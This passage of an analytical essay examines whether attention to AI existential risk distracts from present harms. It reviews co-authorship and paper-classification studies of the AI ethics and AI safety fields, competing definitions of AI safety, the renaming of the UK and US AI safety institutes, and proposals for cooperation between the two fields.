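Comparing liberals with conservatives might provide a better test. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45 to 44 per cent (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). If worry about extinction displaces worry about present harms, liberals' concern about bias or privacy should have fallen relative to conservatives' over the same years. Researchers would still have to allow for other reasons why the two groups' opinions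 changed.

### Media coverage and online interest

The first premise is especially plausible for the media, because a front page has room for only a few stories. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, accepted that immediate and longer-term safety could compete for coverage. She thought most articles about advanced AI were so alarmist that she would be "very happy" if the media stopped writing about superintelligence and covered today's systems instead.

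Counting articles would be a start, but the share of coverage can mislead. Suppose a newspaper publishes 90 articles on present harms and 10 on extinction in August, then 90 and 60 in September. The share about present harms falls from 90 to 60 per cent, although the number of articles about them stays the same. The extra extinction coverage distracted from present harms only if the newspaper would have published more than 90 articles about those harms in September without it.

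Most of the available evidence concerns an earlier surge in attention to existential risk, in the spring of 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) relies on an analysis by Grunewald from later in 2023. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" increased after the surge, as did searches for four of the five AI ethics organisations in the analysis. Several critics of existential-risk talk, including Emily Bender, also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

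ChatGPT could also have caused the increase, because it had made people more interested in almost everything to do with AI. If ChatGPT raised searches about bias by 40 per cent and warnings of extinction lowered them by 10 per cent, these searches would still have risen overall.

Grunewald tried to correct for this with a statistical model that accounted for general interest in AI. Interest in existential risk had no clear effect on ten of the 14 search topics. It was associated with more searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software, and with fewer searches for "copyright" and "AI ethics". Grunewald acknowledges that the model probably leaves out other causes, so these small, mixed effects are weak evidence in either direction.

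The new Twitter followers are even harder to interpret. A journalist writing about extinction may phone Bender for a quote, and some readers will then follow her. They may also read what she writes about present harms, in which case the coverage of extinction would have drawn attention to those harms. But if she spends her week answering questions about extinction, she has less time to write about anything else.

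### Funding and talent

Krakovna compares the funding for present and future problems to "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". Donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk paid for research on advanced AI because it interested them, and in her view they were unlikely to support safety work that applied only to current systems. If so, *s* in the notation above would be close to zero. The Future of Life Institute's first grant programme had also paid for some work on AI's economic and legal effects.

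This is plausible for donors who had already made up their minds, but Krakovna gives no figures and was writing in 2018. It is less plausible for a government or university with a single budget for AI research. Donors' interests can also change in response to arguments. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on health in poor countries. If the case for AI safety changed Open Philanthropy's priorities, the money might otherwise have gone to global health rather than AI ethics.

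Loi and colleagues cite an estimate that Open Philanthropy has spent $336 million on AI safety research. This shows that existential risk attracts a lot of money, which is the distraction argument's second premise, but the argument also depends on its third premise.

Grunewald looked for the loss itself in grants to organisations that work on present harms. The figures below are for the Ford Foundation's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League and to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded:

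| Recipient | 2021 grant | August 2023 grant | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years | Up from $114,000 to about $443,000 |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years | Up from about $333,000 to $550,000 |

In November 2023, ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These grants are good evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but slower effects would be harder to detect from them, because foundations can take many months to approve a grant and the AI boom may have made donors more generous to everyone in the field.

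Krakovna thought advanced AI safety drew a negligible amount of talent from other subjects because so few people worked on it. The field has grown since then, so this may no longer be true. She also expected advanced AI safety and bias research to attract different people, with those who cared most about social justice choosing to study bias.

Loi and colleagues examined job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025. They thought both companies were right to test for chemical and biological dangers, but found fewer research openings on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers. Nobody can tell from one set of advertisements whom the companies would have hired otherwise. Still, competition between the two kinds of research is more plausible within a single company, where a manager with ten posts to fill has to divide them between teams.

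### Lawmaking

Swoboda and colleagues point out that politicians continued to act on present harms after 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on issues such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller models.

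The veto shows that concern about existential risk does not always prevail, but the bill may still have drawn attention from present harms, because legislators and their staff spent time on it that they might have given to other issues. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing the number of hearings on, say, facial recognition in states that debated a catastrophic-risk bill and in similar states that did not.

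Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as climate summits discuss global warming more than local air pollution. This is a reasonable defence of the agenda, provided that national governments deal with the less global risks.

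Loi and colleagues describe a less visible route, through congressional staff. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz on the staff of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Funders can evidently gain access to lawmakers this way, but the example doesn't include any measure on present harms that Heinrich dropped or delayed.

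Attention to existential risk sometimes helps work on present harms. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which warns about existential risk and published Krakovna's article, announced that Florida's governor had told state agencies to work with it on harm from AI companion apps. The plan includes training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm. The institute probably had more money and influence because of its concern about extinction, though an organisation without that concern might have done the same work.

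### Swoboda and colleagues' verdict and a reply

Swoboda and colleagues turn the popular version of the argument into a list of four supposed effects of talking about existential risk:

- Hype and investment in AI increase.
- Technology executives dominate policy debates and promote self-regulation.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws about future AI instead of present AI.

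For each one they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion after 2022, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings about existential risk. This also answers Marcus, who gives no evidence that investors would have spent less without the warnings. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported".

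They concede that some trade-offs are real, because a measure such as removing biased text from training data may do little to reduce existential risk. They therefore accept that "some" distraction could occur, but doubt that it would be significant.

The paper's seven co-authors include Carina Prunkl, who helped devise the four dimensions, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. The paper is right that critics have rarely shown that attention to existential risk causes neglect of present harms. But it holds its own argument to a looser standard when it treats growing interest in AI ethics as evidence against distraction, since ChatGPT could also explain that growth. It also takes most of its evidence on attention and funding from Grunewald, so it adds little independent evidence on either.

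Loi and colleagues do not mention the paper, but their position implies a good reply to it. They object to the longtermist method of ranking risks, in which the number of future people outweighs any present harm. They write that "one framework is designed to override the other". On this view, steady funding for AI ethics in 2023 shows only that few institutions had adopted the method by then.

The reply works against strong longtermism, at least where nothing limits the calculation. It is weaker against Shulman and Thornley's argument from people alive today, because the benefit they calculate is finite and other projects can exceed it. How much institutions rely on the method is a factual question, which Loi and colleagues answer mainly with examples such as the fellowship.

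Even clear proof of diversion would not settle whether attention to existential risk is a distraction. When a factory explodes, a hospital may move nurses from routine appointments to the emergency ward. The patients who had appointments lose something real, but few people would call the explosion a distraction. Calling something a distraction implies that the resources should have stayed where they were. Whether they should have depends on how large each risk is and how much additional work would reduce it. For this reason, Grunewald came to think that the two sides should argue about the risks themselves. Ball's complaint is about who decides what the public discusses, so it would remain even if the two sides agreed about the risks.

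## How the labels "ethics" and "safety" affect research, institutions and cooperation

According to the distraction argument, AI ethics and AI safety compete for the same attention and money. Even so, the two fields may share researchers, methods and problems, or they could have little contact outside disputes in the press. Two research teams have counted papers to find out which description is more accurate.

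### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences were large, general ones on machine learning or language processing. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics terms. A language model then removed papers that were not about either subject, which left 6,442.

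A paper that matched only safety terms counted as "pure safety", one that matched only ethics terms counted as "pure ethics", and the rest were "mixed". Roytburg and Miller classified authors in the same way, by combining the scores of all their papers:

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,442 papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| 20,690 authors | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| 4,564 authors with at least two papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

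They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1 per cent of the links were between authors in the same group, and concluded that the divide is "not merely rhetorical but structural".

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, which shows that about half of these authors had used terms from both fields. It is also unclear how Roytburg and Miller counted these mixed authors. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot be linked, because any paper they wrote together would have to contain only safety terms and also only ethics terms. Every link between the groups must therefore involve at least one mixed author. The percentages also fit a count with two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned each mixed author to a side, though they don't explain how.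 The 83.1 per cent therefore reflects which way authors lean, and many of them have worked on both subjects.

The share of links that stay within one group is still well above chance. The published figures imply that safety authors account for about 55 per cent of link ends and ethics authors for 45 per cent. If links formed at random, about half (0.55² + 0.45²) would stay within one group.

But some of the excess comes from the method. If two people write all their papers together, those papers contain the same terms, so both people are automatically put in the same group. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among the authors at random, which removes this built-in similarity along with any real preference for one's own side. A fairer test would classify each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together.

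Shuffling the labels is more informative about another of their claims, that contact between the fields depends on a few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0 per cent of these chains, compared with 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels. Most of the concentration therefore occurs because a few people in the network write papers with many others, not because of the division between ethics and safety.

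Roytburg and Miller also call the connection fragile because the top 1 per cent's share of the chains fell to zero after they removed the 100 best-connected authors, but it fell to zero with shuffled labels too. Their best evidence of a gap is the more modest finding that chains of up to five links connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels.

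The "mixed" category is also broad, since a single ethics term is enough to put a prolific safety researcher in it. The study shows that people tend to write papers with others who share their interests, as in most sciences, but it is weak evidence that researchers are split into two closed groups.

### Whether silence is refusal

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines how AI ethics and AI safety researchers treat each other's fields. Its 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

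A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. "Engagement" measures how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions. "Integration" measures how far it brings the two fields' ideas together. Treating scores of 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
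| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Overall, 95.4 per cent of the papers fell under disengagement, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define as "a deliberate refusal to engage" with the tensions between the fields. But their scores can't identify a refusal, because a paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score whatever the reason. For example, someone who writes about a faster way to detect tampered training data may have nothing to say about fairness.

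Many of the papers classed as disengaged mention the other field in passing. They make up about 21 per cent of all the ethics papers and 34 per cent of the safety papers.

A single paper is also a poor guide to its author's interests. In Roytburg and Miller's data, only 9.5 per cent of papers were mixed, but 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers were. If someone published one paper on biased hiring and another on deceptive AI, and neither mentioned the other subject, both papers would count as disengaged.

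To check whether ethics and safety researchers refuse to engage with each other's work, a study could start with problems that both fields examine, such as explaining a model's decisions. If papers from each field rarely cited relevant work from the other, that would suggest neglect. Interviews with the authors could then establish whether they had avoided that work or never come across it.

The most striking difference between the fields is in confrontation, which appears in 26 ethics papers and only six safety papers. Häggström noticed a similar asymmetry in the public debate. He found that demands for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention. He says that his sympathies are mainly with AI safety, so the paper count is useful as a different kind of evidence. The asymmetry is not surprising,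 because someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy has a reason to attack research on it, while someone who worries about extinction can easily accept that bias is real.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "radical confrontation" as an effort to discredit the other side, which is a harsh label for some of these papers. One of their examples is the argument that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works better than it often does. This is an ordinary scientific objection, and it may be correct.

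The small categories are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons and changed their scores where the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures no longer measure independent agreement. Reclassifying a few papers would noticeably change a category of 32 but would hardly affect the 95.4 per cent.

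Both teams assumed the division between ethics and safety that they set out to measure. Roytburg and Miller began with two lists of terms, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers mainly by where they found them and acknowledge that they assumed a two-way split. Their rule classifies Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper as AI ethics because it appeared at the AI, Ethics, and Society conference, although its purpose was to question such divisions.

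Researchers could test whether the labels "ethics" and "safety" describe a real division by having a program group authors solely by who writes with whom. The division would be real if the two largest groups matched the labels, but the program might instead find a dozen groups based on technique, country or employer.

### Problems that both fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also coded the risks and remedies in the papers. They found some concerns almost entirely in one field. Only ethics papers discussed the lack of any way to appeal against an automated decision, for example, and only safety papers discussed AI that repeatedly improves itself. But many problems appeared in both, usually with a different emphasis:

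| Problem | Typical emphasis in AI ethics | Typical emphasis in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can explain a model's output | Giving people explanations they can act on | Monitoring and controlling the model |
| Benchmarks measure the wrong thing | Fair outcomes for different groups | Dangerous abilities and unreliable performance |
| Rules for AI are inadequate | Deciding who is liable | Making systems reliable throughout their use |
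| Developers disclose little about training data | Copyright and abusive content | What a model memorises and can do |
| Conditions change after training | Whether the system stays fair | Whether the system still works |

AI ethics and AI safety overlap most directly on the question of which values an AI system should follow. About 31 per cent of the critical bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged papers. In a typical case, researchers ask whose preferences a safety technique should use when it trains a model on human preferences. In confrontational papers, researchers often discuss the same subject but question whether conflicting values can be combined into a single target.

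Technical robustness, a system's ability to withstand attacks and unusual inputs, is at the other extreme. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with it, but none of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers did. This gap matters because a safeguard against one harm can cause another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can bias the models against marginalised groups, which someone measuring only toxicity would miss.

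### What "AI safety" should cover

Anyone who counts safety papers has to decide what AI safety is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three answers:

- **The Safety Conception:** a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI.
- **The Catastrophic Conception:** AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems.
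- **The Engineering Conception:** AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, so a project belongs to it only if it uses that discipline's methods.

They think many researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked, but that these researchers often follow another conception in practice. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, defines the field as preventing "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences", then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risk. The British government also uses a broad definition, the prevention and mitigation of accidental or deliberate harm, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Rough, 2026).

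Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that everyone should adopt the Safety Conception. One of their two reasons is that it explains what existing safety research has in common. Most of that research consists of experiments on current models, and the techniques apply to small harms as well as large ones. They point out that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. Drawing a line between "ethics" and "safety" would hide this shared cause.

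This argument against the Catastrophic Conception is persuasive. Suppose two teams run almost identical experiments on how to stop a chatbot from following harmful instructions. If only one team's paper includes a paragraph about superintelligence, only that paper would clearly count as AI safety research, though the experiments would be equally useful. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider this a form of gatekeeping, because the people most likely to add such a paragraph are those who already worry about catastrophe.

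The second reason is practical. They imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects solely by how much harm each is likely to prevent, the second considers only catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. The first can choose any project available to the other two, so it should prevent at least as much harm as either.

This conclusion holds only if the unrestricted community can judge such different projects well. A hospital's overall goal is to improve health, but it has separate departments for heart surgery and depression because specialists are better at judging work in their own area. A narrower field could prevent more harm than a broad one if its members made fewer mistakes about which projects were promising. The argument therefore gives more support to letting work on all kinds of harm compete for funding than to abolishing specialised fields.

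Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that their definition would take resources away from preventing catastrophes. They reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than other work, a community that judges projects on their merits will still put it first. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more harm, but their argument doesn't depend on this.

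The Safety Conception would make much, but not all, of AI ethics part of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about power, legitimacy and justice are often not about reducing harm. Suppose a city council lets a private company's software decide who gets public housing. Even if the software made fewer mistakes than officials did, residents could still object that nobody elected the company. Research on that objection would fall outside AI safety even under the broadest of the three definitions.

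They recommend that research on social and catastrophic harms appear at the same conferences, and that funders accept proposals that don't mention catastrophe. They also say AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

### The renamed institutes

Governments also had to decide what "safety" covered when they set up public bodies to study AI. Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023. According to The Independent, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised that it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. This use of "safety" was close to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition.

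On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explained that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, but it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

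The same press release quoted Kyle as saying the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the name better reflected what the team had always focused on, and that other parts of the department dealt with bias. Sunak's promise shows the official remit became narrower, but the daily work may have changed less if staff had never spent much time on bias.

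Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute focused on the renamed institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence. It warned that the most advanced models have security weaknesses, so using them for defence could itself threaten national security.

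The institute's work extends beyond crime and weapons. Kyle's statement kept risks from the models themselves within its scope, and the AI Security Institute's featured work includes large experiments on how chatbots persuade people. The new name did not bring new powers over companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but notes that it still depends on the companies' goodwill for access.

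In June 2025, the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave a more political reason. Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess foreign AI systems, and oppose what the department considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

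"Demonstrable" seems to be a test of certainty, but some of the examples meet it better than others. People have already used AI in cyberattacks, while researchers can demonstrate only part of the risk from biological weapons in a laboratory.

The American centre has continued to test models. The Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* reported that in May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that it had renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the agreements allow the government to test models before their release.

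A month later, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on these tests while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd raised the matter with the White House in a published letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Losing those reports would affect researchers outside government more than the name on them would.

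Most of the subjects the British government kept involve criminals or hostile states, so its choice matches "misuse" in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's classification more closely than any of the four dimensions. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" do not explain the choice, because fraud and bias are both present harms that people understand fairly well, yet only fraud stayed on the list.

The names probably had little to do with these changes. In both countries, politicians first decided on their priorities and then chose a name to announce them. A name could still have effects later, for instance by attracting former intelligence officers and putting off sociologists. An experiment could test this by showing people the same job advertisement, with "safety" in the employer's name for half of them and "security" for the other half, and comparing how many apply.

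### Proposals for cooperation

Researchers who want the two communities to work together disagree about what they need to have in common:

| Proposal | What the two sides would share | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Baum (2018) | The aim of benefiting society | Both urge engineers to take responsibility for the effects of their work |
| Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) | Links between present and future problems | Both study how surveillance could become permanent |
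| Stix and Maas (2021) | Support for a particular policy | Both support a ban on certain weapons |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) | A research problem | Both test whether a safety filter treats dialects fairly |

Baum makes the most modest proposal, which is to group fairness researchers and alignment researchers together as people who want AI to benefit society. This shared aim may reduce hostility, but it gives little guidance about what to do, because people who share it can still disagree about whether companies should publish their most capable models.

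Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh point to links between problems, which give each side a reason to care about the other's work. Stix and Maas give several examples in *Bridging the Gap*. The effects of surveillance, automated work and military AI may grow as the technology improves, and the damage they do now could leave society more vulnerable to later dangers. Researchers still have to show that each link exists. If automation weakens governments, safety researchers have a reason to care about jobs, but research on jobs may not be the best way to prevent a catastrophe.

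An incompletely theorised agreement avoids this difficulty because people can support the same policy for unrelated reasons. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a disagreement looks impossible to resolve soon and action is urgent. A famous example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different moral traditions supported.

They suggest four areas where AI researchers could do the same:

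- **Publication:** one researcher wants caution about releasing dangerous work because criminals could use it against vulnerable people, and another because it might speed up the arrival of advanced AI.
- **Military AI:** activists and lawyers with different concerns have already campaigned together for limits.
- **Disinformation:** a society that can't agree on basic facts will handle both present harms and future emergencies badly.
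- **Manipulation and surveillance:** limits would protect people's privacy today and make it harder for a future government to fix its own values in place permanently.

Stix and Maas use historical cases to argue that unity helps. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between two leading scientists, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, left the public with a caricature of nanotechnology and may have reduced the field's political influence. By contrast, biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on standards for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists who opposed missile defences also kept to a few concrete goals, which helped lead to a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972.

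Three selected cases can't show how often unity succeeds, and each has other possible explanations. The missile treaty, for instance, also required both governments to want it. The cases do fit the narrower advice to agree on something specific.

Stix and Maas discuss three weaknesses of their own proposal. An agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also come too early and cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Finally, people may agree only on something vague, such as that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which avoids their disagreement without producing a policy.

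The British institute shows how the first problem can arise. Its original remit covered both bias and catastrophic risks, but ministers later narrowed it and removed bias. A law that reserved part of the budget for each subject would have been harder to undo than a prime minister's promise.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call for critical bridging, in which researchers work on shared problems while stating openly where they disagree. This is closer to Prunkl and Whittlestone's request that people explain their assumptions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest structured debates between the fields and joint attempts to make a system fail. They defend bridging problems, but not bridging communities or worldviews. For example, two researchers can test the same chatbot together without attending the same conferences or agreeing about future generations.

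They identify several problems where joint work seems promising. Ethics and safety researchers already complain that benchmarks do not measure what developers claim, so they could write a common standard for what counts as good evidence. They could also study what happens when many AI systems interact. This subject is neglected, and only six of the papers that engaged with or drew on the other field discussed it.

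Roytburg and Miller propose a joint benchmark that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. Testing both together would expose conflicts between safeguards that separate tests miss. But if a benchmark combined the results into one score, someone would have to decide how much unfairness a gain in security is worth. Reporting the two results side by side would be better.

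An incompletely theorised agreement can be enough to pass a law, but critical bridging is better for designing a system, because engineers need to know exactly how one safeguard affects another.

### The case for separate camps

Some people do not want closer cooperation. Emily Bender was partly talking about power when she said the two sides are "not natural allies". According to Sætra and Danaher, she described the people warning of existential risk as powerful latecomers who overlook critics' earlier work. Someone who accepts that description might expect a merger to leave the older, less wealthy field with less influence. Sætra and Danaher still see a slim possibility of cooperation on a few measures, such as audits of algorithms.

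Ethics researchers could lose influence even if everyone acted in good faith. If a company merged its ethics and safety teams, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend, one manager would decide which problems the combined team studied. A manager who came from safety might think questions of justice were somebody else's job, especially if the team's new definition of safety left them out. Two teams with separate budgets would protect work on those questions better, though they might duplicate some of it.

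Separate groups are more likely to notice each other's mistakes. Suppose two teams review an AI system before its release, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious fault. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they share the same training, methods and assumptions, they may miss the same faults, and the figure could approach 20 per cent. The different habits of the ethics and safety fields are therefore useful, as long as each team examines the system.

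Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept much of this case. They warn that a forced synthesis could weaken independent lines of research, and that bridging might water down useful rules for AI. They also see some value in the other modes, because open confrontation can reveal whose evidence people treat as authoritative, and staying out of the argument can protect a research group's funding and leave it more time for technical work. Stix and Maas likewise reject a full merger, because some policies matter to only one community and a variety of views is generally healthy for a science.

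Separating ethics and safety research does the most damage when one field's remedy affects the other field's problem. A team studying toxic speech and a team studying dialect bias can each do excellent work for years without meeting. But if a company releases a speech filter that only the first team has tested, the filter may block harmless messages from people who speak a minority dialect. To prevent this, the company needs to let the second team test the filter before release and give it the authority to delay the launch, but it doesn't need to merge the teams or give them a common philosophy.
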